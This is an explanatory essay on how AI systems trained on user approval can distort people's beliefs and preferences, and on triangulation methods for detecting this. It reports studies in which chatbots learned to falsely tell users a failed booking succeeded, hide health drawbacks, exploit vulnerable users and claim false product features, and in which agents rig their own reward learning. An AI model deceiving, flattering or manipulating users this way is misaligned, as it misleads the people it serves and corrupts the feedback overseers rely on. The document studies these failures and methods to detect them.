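The growth can begin in the system before any user has changed. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised version of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this version, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by *e*^(*βr*), where *r* is the reward model's score for the answer and *β* is the strength of the training, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1.

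Suppose a user states a false belief, and the original chatbot agrees with it 30 per cent of the time. The reward model scores every agreeing answer half a point higher than every correction, as it would if it had learned from raters who chose the agreeing answer 62 per cent of the time. Training multiplies the original 3 to 7 odds of agreement by *e*^(0.5*β*), where *β* sets how strongly training favours high-scoring answers. With the same mild preference among raters, the trained chatbot agrees 41 per cent of the time when *β* is 1, 76 per cent when it is 4 and 98 per cent when it is 10.

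Training can also reduce sycophancy. Agreement becomes more common if its covariance with *e*^(*βr*) among the original chatbot's answers is positive, and less common if it is negative. Shapira and colleagues tested this on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot's reply. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections, and scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. Generating more answers and keeping the highest-scoring one made sycophancy more common on those questions and rarer on the others.

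Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when people rate answers to their own questions, because someone with a false belief will tend to prefer an answer that confirms it. They have not tested this, but thumbs-up clicks, which OpenAI used in training before the GPT-4o update, come from the people who asked the questions.

### Changing what people want, believe or report

Once a system gives people the answers they reward, those answers may start to change what people want, what they believe, or only what they report.

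Six months of light roast may have given Ruth a taste for it, in which case her orders, answers, ratings and smiles all correctly measure her new preference. Or the subscription's emails may have convinced her, falsely, that dark roast is bad for the stomach. She would then want the same things from a coffee as before but be mistaken about which coffee provides them. Or the app may offer a free bag to anyone who leaves five stars, which would raise her ratings without changing anything else about her.

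Comparing signals works best for detecting changes in reporting, because these usually affect only the signals that the system rewards. A false belief can bias all four signals, but correcting it should reverse most of the effect. A new taste also affects all four, and correcting false beliefs doesn't remove it, so comparing Ruth's present signals can't reveal it. Whether the new taste counts as a distortion depends on the reference condition, a problem Micah Carroll and colleagues have studied in detail.

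*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a small chatbot learns when developers train it directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Other language models played the users, and the cycle of conversation, feedback and training repeated until the ratings stopped rising.

In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip for users who could not see that the booking tool had failed. They tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to win approval by convincing them that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip. In another setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks. This made users more likely to go ahead, and the simulation then had them enjoy the experience and give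 better ratings, an arrangement that Williams and colleagues describe as unrealistic.

The most worrying result came from simulated therapy conversations, where the chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in users who would reward this, even when they made up only 2 per cent of the total. It identified them from what they revealed about themselves and gave everyone else ordinary advice. Averages across users would hardly show the problem, and the trained chatbots often scored no worse than the originals on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. The researchers designed the vulnerable users, so the experiments show that a chatbot can learn to exploit such people, but not how common they are in reality.

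### A learner that assumes fixed preferences

Suppose a news app offers a reader two topics, A and B. At first the reader picks A 40 per cent of the time. Each time the app shows a story about A, the probability of picking A rises by 2 percentage points, so after 20 stories it is 80 per cent. By then the reader's choices, stated preferences, ratings and emotional reactions all favour A 80 per cent of the time.

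If the app treats preferences as fixed, it will infer that the reader always favoured A. The four signals agree, and they correctly reflect what the reader prefers now. But the reader originally preferred B, and the app itself changed that preference.

Using the whole history would not prevent this mistake. If the app measures the reader's preference after every story, the results run from 42 to 80 per cent and average 61 per cent, which still favours A. Only the first four results are below 50 per cent, so an analyst who discarded the oldest data as outdated would lose the best evidence that the reader's preference had changed.

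The steady rise is a warning sign, but the reader may simply have known little about A and found it interesting. To separate the app's influence from other causes, an investigator would need to know how the preference would have developed if the app had shown something else. Even then, the comparison would measure only how much the app had changed the reader, not whether the change was for the better.

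*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes using such a comparison to limit influence. A designer picks a baseline policy for the system, estimates how the person's preferences would develop under it, and caps both the total departure from that path and the largest single step. Because preferences are hard to observe, the designer can instead compare the choices the person would make from a fixed set of options. If the reader would have stayed at 40 per cent under the baseline, a cap of 10 points would stop the app after five stories. The limit depends on the baseline, and people can dispute which baseline to use.

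The app in this example also benefits from influencing the reader. At the start, its best prediction is B, which is right 60 per cent of the time. After 20 stories, it can predict A and be right 80 per cent of the time. Any measure of predictive accuracy would improve, partly because the app has made the reader more predictable. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes earlier work on this incentive for recommender systems to move users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

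The reader's picks will usually, in turn, affect what the app shows. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models both effects together. In each round, a model produces several items and users pick one, and they are more likely to pick items that match their current preferences. Developers train the next version on the picks, and users' preferences move part of the way towards the average of what the new version produces.

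If the training data consists entirely of users' picks, any item with a large enough early advantage eventually becomes the only one the model produces, and users' preferences come to match it completely. In a simple case, there are two opposite topics and the model at first offers both equally often. Under the equations, users who lean slightly towards one topic end up seeing only that topic. Their final preferences look extremely strong but mostly reflect a small initial difference.

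Wei and colleagues prove that if developers add enough data from outside the loop, the system settles at a single end point wherever it began. That end point may still be wrong, because it depends on which outside data the developers chose. The proof also assumes a particular rule for how exposure changes preferences. The experiments on image and text models support the mathematics, but the rule needs evidence from people.

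The feedback loop can also make people more alike. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) cites Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt's finding that training a recommender on users who had already seen its recommendations made their behaviour more uniform without making them better off. An analyst might mistake this uniformity for a widely shared taste.

### How an agent can gain by steering what it learns

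The app's gain in accuracy is an example of a more general problem. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study an agent that learns its reward function, the measure of what it should achieve, while already acting on it. They define a learning process as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible reward function, based on everything the agent has done and observed. They then define two ways such a process can go wrong.

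- A process is *riggable* if the agent's choice of actions can change the reward function it should expect to end up with, averaged over the possible outcomes.
- A process is *influenceable* if it does more than discover facts that are outside the agent's control. In an uninfluenceable process, the environment determines how likely each reward function is to be right, and the agent's actions affect only how much it finds out.

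Riggable processes are one kind of influenceable process. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the difference with the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking is the easier goal, with a reward of 10, compared with 1 for medicine.

Suppose the parents always agree, but the child doesn't know which career they favor. Asking either parent reveals the same fact, so the process is uninfluenceable. If instead the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a goal by choosing whom to ask, which makes the process riggable. A child who wants the highest score will ask the mother.

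In the intermediate case, each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. Whichever parent the child asks, there is a 50 per cent chance of "banker", so the child can't shift the expected result and the process is not riggable. But when the parents would disagree, the answer depends on whom the child asks. This makes the process influenceable, because nothing outside the child's control determines which career is right.

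This kind of influence can do harm even though the average stays the same. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black in a chess game, and the agent's goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. Each colour still has a 50 per cent chance of being the one the agent wants to win, so the process is not riggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the goals and then loses deliberately.

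An agent that can rig its own learning process can end up behaving in ways that are bad by every standard it might learn. Suppose the mother will say "banker", the father will say "doctor", and the agent loses one point for asking the mother, whichever career is right.

| Action | Reward if banking is the right goal | Reward if medicine is the right goal | Goal the agent adopts | Reward the agent counts |
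|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banking | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Medicine | 1 |

Asking the father is better by one point under either goal. The agent still asks the mother, because it compares 9 points as a banker with 1 point as a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that, for every riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions would produce this kind of failure.

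An agent may also gain by not asking. In one of their simulations, the agent could predict that both parents would say "doctor", but until it asked, the learning rule gave each career a weight of one half. So it went straight for the banker's money without asking and counted a reward of 4.9, which is half of 10, minus a small penalty for moving. Under the goal both parents would have given it, the agent scored −0.1, when it could have scored 0.9. A subscription that makes more money from light roast may likewise gain by never asking Ruth about dark.

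As a counterfactual remedy, Armstrong and colleagues propose that the agent learn from the feedback people would have given if it had followed a fixed default behaviour. For instance, it could pursue the goal that someone would have written down and put in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent could still write its own note, but that note would not be evidence of what the person would have written. For Ruth, the question might be which coffee she would prefer after six months of receiving both roasts equally often.

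This removes the gain from steering, but someone has to choose the default and estimate what would have happened under it. It is also hard to combine with continuous feedback. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, so designers would have to decide a great deal in advance.

Their agent plans ahead and understands how its actions will affect what it learns. Chatbots trained on user feedback can learn to influence users without planning to. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the chatbot produced varied answers at random, and training made the well-rated ones more common. If an answer got a good rating by misleading the user, it needed to occur only once or twice for training to start reinforcing it.

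### Experiments on sycophantic advice

The simulations and proofs show that a system can gain approval by influencing the people it learns from. The strongest evidence that this happens with real people comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026). In three experiments, 2,405 people received advice about conflicts with others from a source that either endorsed or disapproved of the user's conduct.

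In two of the experiments, people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from an online forum, where members had judged the person asking for advice to be in the wrong. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Afterwards they rated, on seven-point scales, how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

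People who had received sycophantic answers were more convinced that they were right, by 1.04 points (25 per cent) for the real conflicts and by 2.04 and 1.53 points for the imagined ones. They were also less willing to repair the relationship, by 0.49 points for the real conflicts and by 1.45 and 1.03 points for the imagined ones. In letters to the other person, 50 per cent of them apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of the others.

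People rated the quality of the same answers about 9 to 15 per cent higher. In the imagined disputes with an AI adviser and in the live conversations, they also trusted the sycophantic chatbot 6 to 9 per cent more and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. None of these ratings would have revealed the effect on apologies.

These signals could hardly have been independent of the change in judgement. People who have become surer that they are right have a reason to think well of the advice that supported them. Many participants called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" or "fair". In one of the experiments, Cheng and colleagues told some people that a human had written the answer and others that an AI had. People trusted the answer less when they thought it came from an AI, but it changed their judgement just as much.

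The main weakness is that the experiments compared endorsement only with disapproval. They had no neutral version because people often took neutral answers as mild endorsement. The difference between the groups could therefore come from sycophantic answers making people more stubborn, critical answers making them more contrite, or both. Also, except for the letters, the evidence about repair is only what people said they intended to do.

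Ibrahim and colleagues did include a neutral assistant, and their results suggest that part of the difference may come from the disapproval. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic assistant did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with a neutral assistant. This doesn't directly contradict Cheng and colleagues, since a person can feel more in the right without blaming anyone else more.

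Their three-week experiment gives some evidence that sycophancy changes what people want as well as what they believe. People normally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but users of the sycophantic assistant had a weaker preference for this than users of the neutral one, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 against 5.70, although they spent no less time with others. The difference in preference appeared early and persisted, but did not clearly grow with use. Users did feel increasingly understood by the assistant, and this feeling grew faster with the sycophantic version. A company that tracked it over time might conclude that its product was improving, even though the assistant had not changed and kept no memory of earlier conversations.

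### Ratings of real conversations

Experiments can show cause and effect, but they use conversations that researchers have arranged. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for ones that could distort what users believed, valued or did. In the clearest cases, Claude confirmed a user's theory of persecution, called a user's partner "toxic", or wrote romantic messages that the user sent word for word.

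In a sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort beliefs, and even fewer had severe potential to distort values or actions. To find out how users rated conversations like these, the researchers used a separate set of more than 500,000 that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. An AI classifier sorted these by their potential for distortion.

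Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those with the same potential to distort values or actions. Ratings were also above average when users seemed to have actually adopted false beliefs. They were well below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values or made moral judgements that were not really theirs, and these users often expressed regret.

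One explanation is that people can regret a message they have sent but cannot object to a false belief while they still hold it. Most users who had adopted such beliefs kept expressing them. If this is right, user ratings can reveal some harmful influence on actions, at least once the consequences are clear, but are nearly useless for detecting influence on beliefs.

However, the low ratings partly result from the method. A transcript rarely reveals a person's real values, so the classifier used signs such as regret to classify an action or judgement as distorted. People who regret following advice tend to rate it badly. Someone who sent a message that did not reflect their values and never mentioned it again would not appear in this group.

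The design has other limits. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer, so the study cannot show that the potential for distortion caused the high ratings. People who bring personal problems to a chatbot may be easier to please than people who need help with broken code, although Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across topics. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, users chose whether to give one, and the classifier made mistakes. The researchers also saw each conversation in isolation, so they could not tell what users did or felt afterwards.

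The proportion of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. A system gradually influencing its users would produce such a rise, but so would a change in who left feedback or a greater willingness to confide in chatbots. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to any single cause.

A bias in user ratings also does not have to carry over into training. The researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to invite distorting answers and generated up to 32 answers to each. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers then picked the best. Picking from more answers did not much change how often the chosen answer was distorting. The reward model therefore did not correct the problem, but it did not make it worse either, whereas training on raw thumbs-up clicks might.

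### Advice that moved people away from their first leaning

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found a much more reassuring result. About 1,500 people each made 10 decisions from a set of 30, which included investing money, sharing it with a stranger, forecasting and estimating a tax bill. For each decision, people said which way they were leaning, then either made their final choice immediately, first talked to an ordinary chatbot for up to four minutes, or first talked to one with an added instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning.

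The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet talking to it brought people with opposite leanings closer together. Without a chat, their final choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart, and chatting reduced this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. The reduction was at least marginally significant in 10 of the 30 tasks. The gap seemed to widen in only one, where people priced two bags of coffee, which could easily be chance with so many tasks.

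Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82 per cent wrongly expected the chatbot to push people further towards their leanings. Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot helped by mentioning things people had overlooked, even while it flattered them. In tasks with a correct answer, people who had used it made errors 0.12 standard deviations smaller.

With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77 per cent of considerations supported the user's leaning. The extra sycophancy removed most of the moderating effect, leaving the gap between the two groups about the same as without a chat.

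Participants did not prefer the more sycophantic chatbot either. They rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want to use it again. These differences are tiny, and the last could be due to chance, but they don't support the idea that users always reward more flattery.

### Why the experiments seem to disagree

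Much of the apparent conflict arises because the experiments made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval, while Conlon and Schwardmann's main result comes from comparing a chatbot with no advice. Comparing their two chatbots with each other gives a result in the same direction as Cheng's, because people stayed closer to their first leaning after talking to the more sycophantic one. A conversation with a moderately sycophantic chatbot can therefore make people's choices less extreme overall, even though the sycophancy reduces this effect.

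The comparisons also help to explain why users' preferences differed between the studies. People in Cheng's experiments preferred endorsement to disapproval, and people in the experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues preferred a sycophantic assistant to neutral and challenging ones. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants chose between a sycophantic chatbot and an even more sycophantic one. All three results would make sense if people like agreement up to a point and are then indifferent to more or slightly put off by it. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current chatbots may already be close to that point. If so, companies have little reason to make them either more or less sycophantic.

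The subject matter probably matters too. People have more at stake in believing that they treated a friend well than in a forecast of a company's earnings, and a chatbot can offer more useful information about the forecast. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm when it involves a person's identity or self-image. Their moral tasks, such as giving money to a stranger, showed no clear difference from the others, but none asked people to judge their own past behaviour. An experiment would help to settle how much each explanation contributes if it gave people endorsing, neutral, critical or no advice about both kinds of subject.

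Moderation also influences the choices from which an analyst infers preferences. An analyst who saw only the choices people made after using the ordinary chatbot would underestimate the difference between the two groups by about a fifth. Those choices may be better informed. There is evidence that they were in tasks with a correct answer, but choices about matters of taste can't be checked that way.

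People's confidence is not a good substitute for measuring their accuracy. Participants were more confident in their choices after talking to the ordinary chatbot, which Conlon and Schwardmann take as a sign that it had told them something useful. But the more sycophantic chatbot raised confidence further while apparently improving accuracy less.

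## Run tests that can reveal a shared distortion

Collecting more of the same signals cannot separate a preference from a distortion, so an investigator needs a situation in which the two would produce different results. Thinking of one takes less effort than running an experiment, so it makes sense to work out the situation on paper first.

Suppose the coffee subscription has added a chatbot to help customers whose coffee tastes bitter. Customers click thumbs-up, choose the chatbot over the phone line, say they want to keep it and sound cheerful when staff call them. The company has decided that customers want the chatbot to help them get less bitter coffee, but suspects that they are responding to the chatbot's flattery.

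### Write down which causes reach which channels

The company begins with a table that has a row for each suspected cause and a column for each channel. In each cell it writes which way the cause should push that signal. It also adds a column for a possible new source, which is coffee samples from customers. Four weeks after getting advice, customers would post back a spoonful of ground coffee, and a technician who has not seen the conversations would check whether the grind was coarse enough.

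| Suspected cause | Rating | Choice | Stated preference | Emotional reaction | Technician's check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot words its advice agreeably (framing) | + | + | + | + | 0 |
| Customers do not notice that the advice is vague (limited attention) | + | + | + | + | − |
| Customers want to hear that their expensive grinder is not at fault (motivated reasoning) | + | + | + | + | − |
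| Customers want to be polite to staff (social desirability) | 0 | 0 | + | + | 0 |
| Months of use have taught customers to expect praise (system influence) | + | + | + | + | 0 |

(A plus means that the cause makes the chatbot look better than it is, a minus that it makes it look worse, and a zero that it should have no effect.)

The company could detect politeness with the signals it already has. People give ratings and make choices in private but talk to staff on the phone, so politeness would make what they say more positive and their voices more cheerful, but wouldn't change their ratings or choices. The other four rows have a plus in every existing channel, so agreement between those channels is no evidence against any of them. The technician's check is worth paying for because none of the five causes should improve its result.

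Epidemiologists make similar lists. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Triangulation in Environmental Epidemiology for EPA Human Health Assessments* (2022), Neil Pearce advised listing the possible biases in each study, with their likely strength and direction. He preferred this to the common practice of scoring studies for quality and discarding those with low scores. A low-scoring study can still be useful if its bias runs in the opposite direction to the bias in the other studies.

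The company should complete the table before it sees any results, because afterwards it is easy to blame an unwelcome result on whichever bias fits. *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* (Treur, Lukas and colleagues, 2024) recommends also recording what each method should find if the suspected effect is real and if it isn't. It describes a study of education and well-being whose researchers said in advance that one of their four methods was too weak to give a statistically significant result. They planned to check only whether that method's estimate was in the same direction as the others.

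### Find a source that the cause cannot reach

Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, set out five minimum criteria for triangulation:

1. Compare at least two approaches, and ideally more, whose main sources of bias are different and unrelated.
2. Make sure that they address the same underlying question.
3. Take into account how long, and at what time, each approach assumes people were exposed to the thing under study.
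4. State the main sources of bias in each approach.
5. State the direction of each bias where possible, and ideally include approaches whose biases run in opposite directions.

A source of bias here means the process that produces it, so two biases with the same name can have different sources. Ruth's colleagues look down on dark roast, and her parents might look down on expensive coffee of any kind. Both attitudes would cause social desirability bias, but what she says at work and at her parents' house would be wrong for different reasons.

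Investigators can sometimes block a cause of distortion completely, as a list experiment blocks social pressure by hiding individual answers. When that is impossible, evidence that the same cause would distort in the opposite direction is just as useful. Treur and colleagues give the example of research on whether breastfeeding helps children's cognitive development. In Britain, better-off mothers are more likely to breastfeed, so their children might do well because of family wealth. In Brazil, they report, breastfeeding is more common among poorer mothers. If breastfed children did better in both countries, family wealth would be a poor explanation.

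The same idea works for AI answers that may win approval by agreeing with people. A developer can show an answer that takes one side of a dispute to raters on both sides. If agreement affects approval, it should raise ratings from the side the answer supports and lower ratings from the other. Suppose 70 per cent of raters on the supported side approve of the answer, compared with 50 per cent on the other. If agreement adds as much approval in one group as disagreement removes in the other, the effect is 10 points in each direction. An answer that both groups rate highly must have some other appeal, though that could still be its length or confident tone.

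### Change one cause at random

No existing source may be out of a cause's reach, and even a good one differs from the others in several ways at once. An experiment can change one cause and leave the rest alone. The company writes a single piece of advice, to grind the beans more coarsely, in two wordings. The plain version gives the instruction and the reason for it. The agreeable version adds that the customer has a good palate and has asked an excellent question. The company randomly assigns 200 customers to each version and takes every measurement it can from all 400. These are the invented results:

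| Measure | Agreeable wording | Plain wording | Gap in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval: clicks thumbs-up | 62% | 48% | +14 | +4 to +24 |
| Choice: picks the chatbot over the phone line next time | 60% | 47% | +13 | +3 to +23 |
| Stated preference: says the company should keep the chatbot | 65% | 50% | +15 | +5 to +25 |
| Later outcome: has the right grind after four weeks | 45% | 46% | −1 | −11 to +9 |

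The standard error of the approval gap is

√(0.62 × 0.38/200 + 0.48 × 0.52/200) ≈ 0.049,

or about 5 points. The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gap. A gap of 14 points is nearly three standard errors from zero, so chance alone would produce one this large less than once in a hundred experiments. Because the company assigned the wordings at random, it can conclude that the agreeable wording raised approval, though the effect could be as small as 4 points or as large as 24. It cannot conclude that 48 per cent is the undistorted level of approval, since other causes may have raised or lowered approval in both groups.

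The gaps in choice and stated preference show that the wording affects those signals too. So when customers approve of an agreeably worded chatbot, choose it again and ask the company to keep it, the company should not treat the three signals as independent evidence that the advice is good. The three gaps also come from a single experiment on the same 400 people, so if the agreeable group happened to contain more easily pleased customers, all three gaps would be too large.

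The outcome result gives no sign that the agreeable wording helped customers fix their coffee, but it is compatible with anything from an improvement of 9 points to a decline of 11. To show that the wording raised approval more than success, the company has to compare the two gaps directly. They differ by 15 points. If a customer's approval is unrelated to their grind, this difference has a standard error of about 7 points and an interval from about 1 to 29. This is some evidence that approval rose for reasons other than better results, but it is much weaker than it first appears from the table.

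Correlations would have revealed almost none of this. In the two groups' combined data, the difference in wording adds only about 0.02 to the correlation between approval and choice, because customers differ from one another far more than the groups do.

The company did not measure emotional reactions in this experiment, so the plus in that cell of its first table is still a guess.

A negative control would make the experiment more informative. *Evidence triangulation in health research* (Gutierrez, Glymour and Davey Smith, 2025) describes this as a comparison that should be open to the same biases but in which a real effect is implausible. For instance, researchers who suspect that smoking in pregnancy makes children obese also look at fathers' smoking. It tends to go with the same family circumstances but should have little effect in the womb, so a link between fathers' smoking and children's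 obesity points to those circumstances. The coffee company could make both versions of the chatbot reply equally quickly, then ask customers how fast the replies were. If the agreeable version seemed faster, its wording would be affecting judgements unrelated to the advice.

A positive control is a comparison with a well-established effect, which any reliable method should detect. The company could send a third group a video that it knows helps people correct their grind. If the technician's check found no improvement even in that group, the similar results of 45 and 46 per cent would be better evidence that the check misses improvements than that the wording makes no difference.

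### Measure again later, or measure an outcome

Unlike the other measures, the technician's check comes later, comes from someone else, and records what happened instead of an opinion. Each of these differences can help on its own. The easiest option is usually to ask the same people again later, once they know how things turned out.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this with chatbots that advise shoppers. A shopper needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and has three to choose from. Only the chatbot can see the features. The researchers trained one version of a small model on judgements made straight after the conversation, and another on judgements made after the evaluator learned whether the purchase met the requirement. A larger language model played both the shoppers and the evaluators during training. This larger model preferred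 the same shop as the majority of real people in all ten scenarios where the researchers compared them.

In the simulations, training the chatbot on immediate judgements raised shoppers' satisfaction but made their actual results worse. The chatbot learned, for example, to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they did not. The researchers then recruited 200 people and assigned half to each version of the chatbot. People rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 after deciding what to buy. Buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement, everyone rated their satisfaction again, and buyers could return their purchases.

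| Measure | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on judgements in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |
| Actual result | −0.16 | 0.43 |

(The actual result is −1 for a product that fails the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest product that meets it.)

A company with only the immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer either chatbot. Once people knew what they had bought, the ratings differed by more than a point. The three later measures all favour the second chatbot. They are not independent, because each depends heavily on whether the product met the requirement, but they are still convincing because the researchers had set the requirement and knew which products met it.

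Hindsight was incomplete even here, because people who had bought nothing learned nothing new. For example, someone whom the chatbot had talked out of a suitable television had no reason to lower their rating. Liang and colleagues also show mathematically how the error from unseen consequences shrinks as the evaluator sees further ahead. If each month matters 10 per cent less than the one before, a judgement based on the first month leaves out 90 per cent of the weighted consequences, one based on 11 months leaves out 31 per cent, and one based on 31 months leaves out about 4 per cent.

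That result assumes that the evaluator's mistakes about the outcomes are random and unbiased, and that the person's preferences stay fixed. In the theory behind the method, an immediate judgement depends on the person's beliefs after the conversation, and the chatbot can influence those beliefs. Hindsight replaces them with an outcome that the conversation did not affect. It does not correct for a conversation that changes how the person judges the outcome.

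Outside a shopping experiment, people often have reasons to judge outcomes kindly. If Ruth reviews her grinder after a year, she has had a year to persuade herself that it was worth the money. A user whom a chatbot has convinced that a friend was in the wrong may look back on the end of the friendship as a success. The simulated users who enjoyed smoking after a chatbot had left out the drawbacks would also have approved in hindsight. Waiting works well against false expectations that events will correct, but badly when people can reinterpret the events. It can make matters worse if the system keeps influencing people in the meantime.

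An investigator can reduce this problem by defining success before anyone receives advice, and by having someone who has not talked to the system record whether it happened. Asking Ruth whether her coffee is less bitter than it was in March leaves more room for reinterpretation than having a technician check her grind. But the technician checks only the grind, and a customer with a perfect grind may still dislike the coffee.

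The three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues is the closest real counterpart to the invented one. The sycophantic assistant got better ratings than the neutral one, but at the end of the study the two groups of users did not detectably differ in intellectual humility or in how well they felt other people understood them. Research on human relationships suggests that feeling understood should bring benefits of this kind. These later measures were also self-reports, and they do not show whether the advice was good.

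People also drop out before later measurements. If dissatisfied customers cancel before the four weeks are up, the advice will look better than it was, and if more of them cancel after one wording than another, the comparison will be biased too. In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, about 16 per cent of the people with an assistant dropped out, at similar rates for all three versions.

### How a test can give false reassurance

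A test that compares groups can miss a distortion whose cause is present in all of them. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. One version had access to their earlier conversations, another to their survey answers, and a third to no personal information. How competent and useful people found the chatbot, and how close they felt to it, changed mainly with repeated use, which all three groups shared. Comparing the groups only on the last day would have measured the effect of personalisation but missed most of the change.

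The researchers had found another possible cause of this kind in a pilot, where the model sometimes made conversations more emotional. They rewrote its instructions for every group. If they had missed this problem, it could have affected every group without creating a difference between them. The usual protection is a group with no exposure. Unlike Ibrahim and colleagues, Akbulut and colleagues did not have one, so their evidence about repeated use comes from changes over time, which could partly reflect the daily questionnaires.

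The opposite mistake is to change more than the suspected cause. If the agreeable chatbot also gives different advice, customers may be responding to the advice, and a real preference will look like a distortion. This is hard to avoid with language models. Ibrahim and colleagues gave all their assistants the same instructions on tone and format, and used a second step to remove affirming language from the neutral assistant's answers. Even so, the sycophantic assistant's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others. Cheng and colleagues found that their sycophantic chatbot was also less likely to mention the other person in a conflict or consider that person's point of view. This may not matter for studying the effects of sycophancy, since one-sided advice is one of them. But we can't tell from these experiments how much the pleasant wording alone raised the ratings.

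The coffee company can avoid most of this problem by writing the advice first and changing only the sentences around it. Someone who doesn't know the purpose of the test should then read both versions and write down what each tells the customer to do. A more thorough design varies the advice and the wording separately, so that each customer gets either good or poor advice, in either plain or agreeable wording. If agreeable wording raises approval of poor advice as much as of good advice, its effect doesn't depend on the quality of the advice. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied whether the chatbot sounded more human or more like a machine separately from whether it endorsed the user's conduct.

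Small samples also give false reassurance. With 50 customers in each group, the same 14-point gap in approval would have an interval from −5 to +33, and a careless analyst might report that wording made no difference. A test of that size would detect a true 14-point effect only about three times in ten. Even 200 in each group is too few for the outcome measure. If the agreeable wording reduced success by 5 points, the company would have about a one-in-six chance of detecting it, and would need about 1,560 customers in each group to raise that to 80 per cent. Treur and colleagues still think a weak test can be worth adding if it avoids an important bias, provided the investigator accounts for its weakness from the start.

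Finally, sources that look separate may have the same origin. Lawlor and colleagues would not count several statistical methods applied to one dataset as triangulation, because errors in the data affect them all. *Triangulation in biomedical research*, a commentary on the paper by Gutierrez and colleagues, gives the example of a data source that misclassifies who has a disease, which could bias several methods in the same direction.

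Even different kinds of study can share a flaw. To find out whether a certain type of cholesterol causes heart disease, researchers can run trials of statins, drugs that lower it, or compare people born with and without genes that lower it. But some of these genes act on the same biological pathway as statins. If that pathway affects the heart in some other way, researchers using either method will wrongly attribute that effect to the cholesterol. Lawlor and colleagues recommend using genes that work through a different pathway.

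We can check whether preference signals are independent by tracing each one back to the original observation. A reward model trained on thumbs-up clicks doesn't provide independent evidence about those clicks. A customer service report that summarises what customers said just repeats their stated preferences. The technician's check would no longer be independent if customers sent notes with their ground coffee saying how well the advice had worked.

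### When one source disagrees

When one source disagrees with all the others, it may be the only one the distortion has not reached, or it may be wrong. Counting the sources on each side does not settle which. The table of causes and channels is more useful, because the dissenting source deserves more weight if the investigator wrote down beforehand that a suspected cause should affect every source except that one. An explanation invented after the disagreement appears deserves much less weight, because investigators can nearly always think of one.

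Before choosing between the two, it can help to check that they answer the same question. Lawlor and colleagues discuss three kinds of evidence that lower blood pressure prevents heart disease. Genetic studies found the largest effect, studies that followed people over time found a smaller one, and drug trials found the smallest. The known biases should have produced the opposite pattern, because they exaggerate the effect in the trials and follow-up studies. A better explanation was that the genetic studies reflected about 55 years of lower blood pressure, the follow-up studies 13 and the trials 5. The results were broadly consistent once researchers accounted for this difference. Ruth's smile at the first sip and her opinion after six months can also differ without either being an error.

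Different observers may also see different things. Treur and colleagues cite research on whether drinking in pregnancy is linked to attention problems in children. The pattern depended on whether mothers or teachers reported the symptoms. Teachers see children in class and mothers see them at home, so neither group's reports are obviously more trustworthy.

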